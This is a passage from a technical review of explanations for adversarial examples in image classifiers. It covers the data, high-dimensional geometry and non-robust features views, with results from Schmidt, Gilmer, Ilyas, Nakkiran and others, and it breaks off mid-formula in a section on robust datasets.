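The directions from 513 onwards contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network can classify 85% of test images correctly from them alone. Certified robust accuracy using these directions is no better than guessing. The first 16 directions, by contrast, vary a lot but generalise poorly. Prach and Lampert conclude that CIFAR-10 shares some features of their construction.

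CIFAR-10 only partly resembles the construction, though. In the construction, removing the tiny predictive number leaves the learner with a random table. In CIFAR-10, removing every direction after the 512th lowers an ordinary network's accuracy by just 3 points, so the larger directions contain plenty that a network can learn from 50,000 images. These results don't show why networks trained on those directions are not more robust.

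Prach and Lampert ruled out one simple alternative explanation, that their networks could not fit the data robustly. After enough passes over the training images, a 1-Lipschitz network achieved almost perfect certified accuracy on them, even at a perturbation length of 1, seven times the usual budget. It did much worse on test images, the same pattern Schmidt and colleagues had found with adversarial training.

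### Robust overfitting

The test performance of ordinary deep networks usually keeps improving or holds steady when training continues after they have fitted every training image. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarially trained networks behave differently. They repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust accuracy on the test set throughout training. They reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 passes through the data and again after 150.

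Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after the first reduction in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. They found it on all four datasets and under both norms they tested, and it was worst on ImageNet. Continuing to train a publicly released ImageNet network at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 reduced its robust accuracy from 37.3% to an average of 14.5%, and the accuracy varied widely from one pass to the next.

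Stopping training early was the most effective single remedy. Choosing the stopping point by test results would inflate the reported accuracy, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to decide when to stop. With a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, close to the 53.3% at the best point in the run. Penalizing large weights, blanking out patches of the training images and blending pairs of images were each tried with training run to the end, and all did worse than early stopping.

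The seemingly substantial advance made by TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, also depended on early stopping. Rice and colleagues found that its reported robust accuracy of 56.6% fell to 49.4% when training continued. Plain adversarial training, stopped early and tested with the same network design and attack, reached 57.7%.

This evidence fits the data view quite well. Overfitting typically occurs when a learner has too few examples, and only adding a large set of images without human labels clearly improved on early stopping. But early stopping only prevents the late decline. Even at its peak, the network failed on 43% of test images, so robust overfitting explains a modest part of the total shortfall.

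The number of images may not fully explain the decline, either. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, attribute it to particular training images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training, and tracked the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest. When the learning rate fell at pass 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard training images and fall on the test set. Accuracy on the easy images barely changed. The effect was stronger with larger perturbation budgets.

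Lee and colleagues interpret this as memorisation, meaning that the network learns the label of each hard image without learning anything that applies to other images. To explain why adversarial training makes this worse, they start with a linear classifier. An easy image lies far from the boundary between the classes, so shifting it by ε barely affects the loss. A hard image lies close to the boundary, so the same shift makes it much harder to fit, which gives it more influence over the weights.

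The timing alone is weak evidence, since many things change when the learning rate falls. Lee and colleagues also removed the hard images after pass 100 and continued training on the rest. Robust test accuracy improved, and by more than clean accuracy did when they did the same with an ordinary network. They accept, citing Schmidt and colleagues, that adversarial training needs more data. But their smaller training set produced a more robust network, so the number of images can't be all that matters.

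### From chosen distributions to photographs

A lower bound for one distribution doesn't apply to another unless someone shows that the second contains the first. Schmidt and colleagues point out that any more complicated problem that can simulate their Gaussian model would be at least as hard, but neither they nor Prach and Lampert show that classifying photographs is such a problem.

Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons their bound might not apply to real images. The noise could be much smaller than they assumed, or the learning algorithm could start with information about the right answer. They draw the pattern θ at random and prove that every algorithm does badly on average over all possible patterns. An algorithm that worked only for the patterns found in real photographs would not contradict this result.

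Results for other distributions are mixed. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves that the amount of data needed for robust learning can grow exponentially with the attacker's budget, even for natural distributions and simple families of classifiers. It also proves that efficient robust learning is possible for several families under assumptions about the distribution, if the attacker's budget grows no faster than the logarithm of the input size.

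A theorem in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) makes the role of prior knowledge explicit. Suppose the learner has a finite list F of candidate classifiers, and at least one has robust error δ or less. If the learner picks the candidate with the lowest robust error on the training set, its robust error on new data will be at most δ + δ′ once the number of examples is on the order of

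((δ + δ′)/δ′²) · log|F|.

In Prach and Lampert's problem, the list contains 2^(2^(d−1)) possible tables, so even its logarithm is exponential in d. But if the learner could narrow the list to a trillion classifiers, one of them perfectly robust, the expression would come to about 550 examples for a target robust error of 5%, before an unspecified constant factor. The theorem covers only the number of examples and assumes that the learner can search the whole list, which may take an impossible amount of computation.

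No one has proved the strongest form of the data view, that robust image classification needs more data whatever the method. The experiments support the narrower claim that networks that start from random weights and learn by current methods need many more images for robustness than for accuracy. A learner that starts with better information, perhaps from a network or image generator pretrained on other data, could need fewer. On MNIST, the useful information was that pixels are nearly black or white, but these theorems don't identify the equivalent for photographs.

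## The view that high-dimensional geometry makes classifiers fragile

Another explanation is geometric. Images are points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many high-dimensional spaces have a property called concentration of measure, which means that almost every point is close to any region that is not too small. On this view, a classifier that gets even a small share of inputs wrong must have errors close to almost every input, whatever its design. More training data would then help only by reducing that share.

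### Concentration of measure on a sphere

On a sphere of radius 1, the upper half and all points within 0.1 of it make up 55% of the surface in three dimensions and almost 99% in 500 dimensions. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√500 ≈ 0.045. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so nearly the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator.

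The region can have any shape. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, among regions of equal area, a round cap gains the least area when extended by a fixed distance. Any region covering half the sphere, however scattered, is therefore within 0.1 of at least as many points as a hemisphere is.

Now suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong. To keep its errors as far as possible from everything else, it should gather them into a single cap. In 500 dimensions, the highest 1% of points begin at a height of only 2.33 × 0.045 ≈ 0.10, and most other points are near the equator, so the average distance to an error is also about 0.10. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. In general, if μ is the share of the sphere that the classifier gets wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

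Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This limit rises very slowly as errors become rarer. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in ten million raises it only from 0.10 to 0.23.

### The concentric spheres experiment

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this view on a problem with a known answer. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 20 million new ones and observed no errors.

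They then attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after every step, which keeps the point on its own sphere, so its true label cannot change. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions the attack found no errors, though this doesn't prove there were none.

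A simpler network shows how such rare errors can be so close. After a rotation of the input, it answers "outer sphere" when

Σ α_i x_i² > 1,

where the α_i are 500 learned coefficients. The network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so coefficients that are too large and too small mostly cancel out. An attacker can undo the cancellation by moving the point towards axes whose coefficients are above 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, well over half of its coefficients fell outside the correct range. It still made no errors on 20 million test points, and they estimated its error rate at 10⁻¹¹ or less. Trained on 50 million points, it learned a perfect solution.

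They also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million weights. For each network, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for its error rate. The networks could therefore become much more robust on this problem only by making fewer errors.

High dimension doesn't rule out a robust classifier here. A classifier that checks whether the input's length is below 1.15 is never wrong, and no change shorter than 0.15 can alter its answer. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses concentration to build a robust classifier from data. The method links every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41. This links nearly all pairs on the inner sphere but not pairs on the outer sphere, which are typically 1.84 apart. A small perturbation doesn't change this pattern. The geometry explains why a few errors do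 so much damage, but it doesn't explain why training leaves those errors in place.

### General theorems and their assumptions

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody extended the argument to any space in which measure concentrates. For a distance b, let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can be farther than b from a region containing at least half of all inputs. They proved that if a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b), more than half of all inputs are within b of a misclassified input.

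To prove this, suppose that at least half of the inputs were "safe", meaning farther than b from every error. By the definition of α(b), at most a share α(b) of all inputs could be farther than b from this safe half. The errors make up a larger share than that, so some error would be within b of a safe input, which is a contradiction. A similar second step extends the result from half of the inputs to nearly all.

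In many spaces, such as points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, α(b) shrinks like exp(−k·b²n) for some constant k, when distances are scaled so that the whole space has a size of about 1. A perturbation of order 1/√n is then enough. If the attacker's budget is instead the number of entries changed, a similar result holds for any distribution whose entries are independent. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether real images form a concentrated space.

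Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, did not need to assume any initial errors. They assumed that the classifier gives a label to every point of the cube of possible images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Choose a class that receives at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest density of that class's images, where images spread evenly over the cube would have a density of 1. The share of the class's images that the classifier either gets wrong or can be made to get wrong by a change of ℓ2 length ε is at least

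1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

With U = 1 and the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, the guarantee is 93%. But it disappears once U exceeds about 15, and photographs are far more concentrated than that. If every pixel value in a class of CIFAR-10 images stayed within half of its range, U would be at least 2^3,072, a number with 925 digits. Even a budget of 10 would give no meaningful guarantee at that density.

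The bound is weaker still for ℓ∞ attacks. For perturbations of size 8/255, it guarantees nothing even when U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues found that some regions of the cube expand almost as slowly under the ℓ∞ norm as their inequality allows, so the weakness is not just due to a loose proof.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made an assumption better suited to photographs. They supposed that a generator g turns a list z of d independent normal random numbers into an image, and that it is smooth: changing z by some length changes the image by at most L times that length. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the share of images whose label a perturbation of length η or less can change is at least

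1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L this is 83%. If the images are scaled so that their typical length is about √d, where d is the number of random inputs to the generator, then 2L is comparatively small when L is much smaller than √d. The number of random inputs can be far smaller than the number of pixels. The theorem applies to every classifier, including human vision. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people resist small perturbations, a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional input cannot be a correct model of natural images.

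*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) continues this line of work for image networks with random weights.

### Whether the theorems explain fragility on real images

Shafahi and colleagues separate the effect of dimension from the effect of the data with a thought experiment in which each pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a b × b block of identical pixels. The enlarged image has b² times as many dimensions but contains the same information. Any classifier for the original digits also works on the enlarged ones if each block is first averaged back to a single pixel. Averaging reduces a perturbation's ℓ2 length by a factor of at least b, so the classifier can withstand perturbations b times as long on the enlarged digits. The ℓ2 length of the images also grows by a factor of b, so the best possible robustness relative to image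 size is unchanged.

Ordinarily trained networks nevertheless became much more fragile on the enlarged digits. The data don't make this fragility unavoidable, so Shafahi and colleagues attribute it to the training process. Adversarially trained networks withstood perturbations that grew in proportion to b, as the theorem predicts.

Shafahi's group also compared CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, with MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 values. Networks were far more fragile on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. The group suggests that CIFAR-10 images are more varied and less concentrated, which lowers the limit on robustness for every classifier. This explanation is plausible, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody knows the value of U for either.

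Real networks fall well short of the limits researchers have estimated. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. MNIST digits vary mostly along a few directions, so errors placed far out along one of these can be both rare and distant, which is impossible on a sphere because it is the same in every direction.

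Fawzi and colleagues estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 with an early image generator that takes 100 random numbers as input. They calculated that, for any classifier, a perturbation of at most 10% of a typical image's length would change the label of at least a quarter of the images. An ordinarily trained network needed a perturbation of only 0.02%, 500 times smaller than the limit, and an adversarially trained one needed 0.2%, 50 times smaller. Their estimate of the generator's smoothness may be too pessimistic, which would make the true limit lower, but by their estimate concentration accounts for only a small part of the fragility they measured.

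### Distances between classes

If images of different classes are always far enough apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust in any number of dimensions. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this separation in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by finding the closest pair of training images with different labels. In the ℓ∞ norm, that pair was about 0.21 apart on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 apart on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The usual perturbation budget for both datasets is 8/255, or about 0.031.

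These distances are large enough for a robust classifier to exist on the samples. One such classifier gives every input the label of the nearest image in the collection. A perturbed CIFAR-10 image stays closer to its original than to any image from another class unless the perturbation exceeds 0.105, which is half of the 0.21 separation and more than three times the budget. Yang and colleagues concluded that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on these images, although other researchers had proved that they do for certain artificial data.

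This is a good reply to the claim that the CIFAR-10 images themselves rule out robustness at 8/255, but it is a much weaker argument about all photographs. The smallest distance in a collection can shrink but not increase as images are added, and an image halfway between a cat and a dog may exist even if nobody has photographed it.

Large distances between samples are also compatible with extreme concentration. If the 500-dimensional sphere is divided into two classes, the upper half and the lower half, about 97% of points are within 0.1 of the boundary. Yet in a sample of 10,000 points, the closest pair would be about 1.25 apart, as on Gilmer's inner sphere. A nearest-neighbour classifier would classify every sampled point correctly, even after changes of up to about 0.6, but it would be right on only about 55% of new points. Prach and Lampert's nearest-neighbour estimate suggests that CIFAR-10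 is similarly sparse. Yang's measurements therefore do not show whether anyone can learn a robust classifier that works on new images.

### Whether adversarial examples are on the data manifold

Random pixel values almost never look like a photograph. Researchers often assume that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. This suggests a different geometric explanation for fragility. The network is trained only on points on the manifold, so its outputs just off the manifold could be arbitrary, and an attacker can get there with a small change to the image.

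The concentric spheres are a counterexample to the claim that all adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, because the attack on them never left it. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) found that ordinary attacks on image classifiers produced images off the manifold, but attacks restricted to the manifold also succeeded. They regarded the on-manifold examples as ordinary generalisation errors that better accuracy would remove.

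Fawzi and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10 by comparing attacks that could change a generated image in any way with attacks that had to produce another image from the same generator. Each figure is the perturbation length enough to change the label of a quarter of the images, as a percentage of a typical image's length.

| Network | Any change | Must stay on the generator's manifold |
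|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Adversarial training | 0.20% | 0.83% |

The perturbation needed to fool the ordinary network was about 30 times shorter when it could leave the manifold. Adversarial training reduced that ratio to about four. It made the network ten times more resistant to unrestricted attacks, but only 1.4 times more resistant to attacks on the manifold. Off-manifold directions therefore account for most of the ordinary network's extra fragility and most of the robustness that adversarial training adds. These figures depend on a generator from the 2010s, whose outputs only approximate real photographs.

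Fawzi and colleagues also proved that any classifier can be modified so that leaving the manifold reduces the distance an attacker must move by at most a factor of two. The modified classifier replaces each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce, then classifies that image. If an attacker moves a generated image x to x′, the replacement is no farther from x′ than x is, because x is itself a candidate. By the triangle inequality, the replacement is at most twice as far from x as x′ is. To change the answer, the attacker must therefore move at least half the distance from x to the nearest on-manifold error. The modification leaves clean accuracy on generated images unchanged, but it requires a search for the nearest image for every input and does not fix on-manifold errors.

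In *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, Huang (2026) distinguishes between whether an error exists near an image and whether a particular attack can reach it. A failed on-manifold attack is evidence about whether that attack can reach an error, but only indirect evidence about whether one exists.

### The dimension of a network's own classes

The theorems above concern the dimension of the images or of the space around them. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the important dimension belongs to the network, and that training can change it. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs that it confidently assigns to that class:

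PM = { x ∈ [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to class c and D is the number of pixel values. Photographs of cats make up a tiny part of a network's cat manifold, most of which may look like nothing at all to a person.

To sample from the manifold, they start with an image of uniform random noise and take steps like those of PGD to increase log p(c | x), with no perturbation budget, until the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of the resulting samples in two ways:

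- **Participation ratio.** Let λ_j be the variance of the samples along their jth principal direction. The ratio is (Σλ_j)²/Σλ_j². It equals k if the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others.
- **Two nearest neighbours.** For each sample, divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. On a d-dimensional surface, this quotient exceeds a value m with probability m^(−d), so the quotients are closer to 1 when d is larger. The estimate comes out too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so for networks it is a lower bound.

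They applied both to 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness, and to the natural images of each class.

| | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | at least about 150 |
| Ordinary network, 0% robust accuracy | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |

Across the 18 networks, dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained them to reduce it. Samples from the ordinary network look like noise. A few samples from the most robust networks are recognisable as animals, but only for classes with the lowest dimension, such as the deer class (participation ratio 80) in Peng's network.

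Salvatore and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, while the ratio for natural images was about 20. They also tested CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption, and counted an image as a match if its score passed a threshold. The ratio was above 135,000 and was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

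To explain why dimension should matter, they replace the perceptual manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two independent random pixel values has a variance of 1/6. Each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance. Within the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first R of that. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. In real networks, too, the distance from random noise to the perceptual manifold was shorter when the estimated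 dimension was higher. Distances from natural images followed the same trend.

The ellipsoid model does not explain adversarial examples at the usual budget. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the longest change that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits. The model also predicts little benefit from closing the remaining gap between networks and natural images. Reducing d from 250 to 10 increases the squared distance only from about 470 to 510, yet attackers still often defeat networks with a ratio of about 250.

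Salvatore and colleagues' data do not establish their claim that high dimension is the fundamental reason adversarial examples exist. The 18 networks differ in architecture, training data and training method, any of which could affect both robustness and dimension. No experiment lowers the dimension directly and then checks whether robustness improves. The 0.9 threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which usually give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give them 95% or more. A robust network's manifold therefore contains only inputs that the network classifies more confidently than a typical test image, which may lower the manifold's estimated dimension.

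The sampling method raises a further doubt. A million samples of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the ordinary network. This is probably because a tiny change to the noise makes this network confident, so the samples are still nearly all noise when the procedure stops. A robust network needs larger changes, which give the samples more of a common pattern and lower the ratio. The estimated dimension and the distance from noise may therefore both measure how easily a small change moves an input into a class, which is very close to what robust accuracy measures.

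In the strict mathematical sense, every non-empty perceptual manifold of a continuous network has all 3,072 dimensions, because a probability above 0.9 stays above 0.9 after any small enough change to the input. The same is probably true of people, who still see a cat after a slight change to any pixel. The figure of 10 to 20 dimensions describes a collection of cat photographs, which is much smaller than the set of all images a person would call a cat, so it isn't clear that a network would have to match that figure to be as robust as human vision.

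The correlation is still informative because adversarial training only perturbs photographs, and nothing guaranteed that it would also make networks harder to fool when starting from random noise. A small change to almost any noise image can make an ordinary network confidently assign it to any class, and robust training greatly reduces this. To test whether dimension is a cause, someone could train networks to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds without using adversarial examples, then measure their robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

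## The view that networks learn predictive but fragile features

On this view, adversarial examples arise because networks learn patterns in images that do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network comes to depend on these patterns, called non-robust features, and an attacker defeats it by reversing them. A robust feature, by contrast, still predicts the label after the worst change that the threat model permits. The data view and the geometric view differ from this one in treating adversarial examples as a sign that the network has learned something wrong.

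Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the idea its best-known form. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y·f(x) ] > 0,

which means that its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if this still holds after the attacker has moved:

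E[ min_(δ∈Δ) y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The low-variance directions that Prach and Lampert found in CIFAR-10 seem to be such features. An ordinary network can classify 85% of images correctly from them, but certified accuracy from them is no better than guessing.

### A conflict that more data cannot remove

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which non-robust features force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Each input has one reliable entry and d weak ones:

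- The reliable entry x₁ equals the label y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- The weak entries x₂, …, x_(d+1) are independent normal numbers with mean ηy and variance 1, for a small η.

With p = 0.95, d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d ≈ 0.054, a single weak entry has the same sign as the label only about 52% of the time. But the average of all the weak entries has mean ηy and a standard deviation of 1/√d, a third of η, so its sign matches the label's 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the reliable entry.

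An attacker who can change each entry by up to 2η, or about 0.11, can subtract 2ηy from every weak entry. This moves their mean from ηy to −ηy, so a classifier that uses their average is now wrong 99.9% of the time. The reliable entry is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.11 cannot flip its sign.

A cleverer classifier might combine both sources of information, but Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for every classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most

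(p/(1 − p))·δ.

The proof uses the fact that, after the attack, the weak entries have exactly the distribution of the opposite class. An input is conflicting if its reliable entry indicates one class and its weak entries come from the other class's distribution, and agreeing otherwise. Let q be the share of conflicting inputs on which the classifier predicts the class indicated by the reliable entry, and r the share of agreeing inputs on which it predicts the class that neither the reliable entry nor the weak entries indicate.

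- On clean data, a share 1 − p of inputs conflict, and the weak entries are right about all of them. The clean error is therefore (1 − p)q + pr.
- Under attack, a share p of inputs conflict, and the reliable entry is right about all of them. The accuracy is therefore pq + (1 − p)r.

When p is at least 1/2, the accuracy under attack is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error. This is because the attacker produces inputs that also occur naturally with the other label, and no classifier can label the same input correctly in both cases.

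With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable entry has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

Schmidt's Gaussian model has a robust classifier that a learner could find with more examples, but here the limit holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. Which classifier is learned depends on the training objective. For slightly larger weak signals (η of at least 4/√d), Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak entries no weight, because an entry with weight w adds only ηw to the average score for the correct class, while the attacker can subtract εw.

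They found similar behaviour in linear classifiers that tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, whereas the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the best-correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

Ilyas and colleagues trace the same effect to a mismatch between two measures of distance. Suppose a classifier receives two measurements. One has mean y and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.02. The best linear classifier divides each mean by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 250. It relies almost entirely on the smaller measurement because that measurement alone is almost always right, while the larger one is right 84% of the time. But a change of 0.2 reverses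 the smaller measurement. That change is ten standard deviations relative to how much the data vary, yet it is small in the ℓ2 norm that limits the attacker. In their model, adversarial training acts as if there were extra noise in every direction, so the classifier relies much less on small measurements.

### Experiments with robustified and relabelled images

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images and left the training method alone. They began with a ResNet-50 that they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The last layer before the class scores contains the features that this network uses. For each training image x, they built a replacement as follows:

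1. Pick another training image at random as the starting point.
2. Adjust its pixels by gradient descent, in 1,000 steps, until the robust network's last-layer features are close to those for x.
3. Give the result the label of x.

Features that the robust network uses should now match the label. Any others should come from the random starting image and so be unrelated to the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these robustified images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built another set using an ordinary network's features. All accuracies below are for unmodified test images.

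| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Networks trained in the ordinary way on robustified images were apparently fairly robust, though much less so than adversarially trained networks. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that fragility is partly a property of the dataset, because the same training method produced a fragile network on one set of images and a more robust one on another.

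Their other experiment tested whether non-robust features are useful by themselves. They used PGD to perturb each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the larger ImageNet images. They then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the result is a set of normal photographs with wrong labels. A new network trained on them nevertheless did well on the original test set with its correct labels:

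| Choice of target class | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet images in nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed by the true class (for example, always the next one) | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed targets make the test particularly severe. If images of the third class are always labeled as the fourth, a network that learned from what a person can see in them would get nearly every test image wrong. The trained network actually got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of the target class.

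This view may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with fixed targets. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

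### Objections to the relabelling experiment

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published a set of replies. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a perturbation can carry a faint trace of robust features. With random targets, the visible content is unrelated to the new label, so even a trace may be enough for a network to learn from. He attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the network's 88% accuracy to this leakage. Leakage cannot easily explain the result with fixed targets, because there the robust features strongly favour the wrong class and a faint trace would not outweigh them.

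Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful feature. He trained one ResNet-18 as the target and ten more from different random starting weights. His attack searched for a perturbation that made the target network choose the wrong class while the other ten still gave the right one. A feature that all the networks had learned would have moved all of them, so the attack had to exploit peculiarities of the target. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

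| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after training on relabelled images, true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy after training on relabelled images, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

With his perturbations, the new network learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels. Even with ordinary PGD, its predictions followed the visible content more often than the non-robust features (40.4% against 23.7%). In his ℓ2 version, they followed the non-robust features more often (33.2% against 27.3%), so which kind of feature a network relies on more depends on the details of the attack.

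Nakkiran also built a dataset that he argues has no non-robust features. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. Pixel values are near −1 or +1, so a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9. A ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images, including those with wrong labels. Its predictions then changed on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The fragility came from memorising wrong labels, which forces the network's output to change sharply over short distances.

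His objection that the definition itself is empty is harder to answer. For every robust feature, one can write down a non-robust function that takes the same values on all real images and differs only on other inputs. By that definition, every dataset has non-robust features, whatever its structure.

The original group replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They said they had meant that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, so removing a network's "bugs" would not be enough to make it robust. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between networks, and that a network trained on them does not learn to classify real images. They would expect this if transfer depends on shared features. Eric Wallace had suggested that the new network might just be copying the old one through its labels. They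 accepted this description, but argued that copying would not produce a network that works on real test images unless the copied features were useful.

Standard attacks do exploit patterns that help classify real photographs, so I think the reply succeeds on this narrower claim, though it concedes more than the original paper's title suggests. Nakkiran's attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time without exploiting such patterns, so a network could stop using every useful non-robust feature and still be fragile.

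Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are. They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using four tasks: ordinary classification and three that need no labels (recognising two altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise). They fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy from the same task with natural images. The lowest ratio across the four tasks was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

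Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning task. They count a feature as "truly useful" only if it works across tasks, which is a reasonable standard for whether it captures something about the objects in the image. But the feature view doesn't need a standard this strict, because features only have to help with classification to explain why classifiers are fragile. The result suggests that training on several tasks at once might discourage networks from using non-robust features, as Li and colleagues propose.

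It is also uncertain whether people are entirely blind to these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed the label a machine would give to an adversarial image. When offered a choice of labels, they did well above chance on most of the images.

### Whether robust data makes a robust network

If a dataset without non-robust features, like the robustified images, were enough to make a network robust, someone could build it once, and everyone else could get a robust network by ordinary training. In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) tried to construct the best possible dataset of this kind.

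The obstacle is that measuring how one training pixel affects the final network's robustness would normally mean training the network again. They avoided this with the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two images as an infinitely wide network would treat them. For such a network, the outcome of training has an exact formula:

f(x) = K(x, X)·K(X, X)⁻¹·Y,

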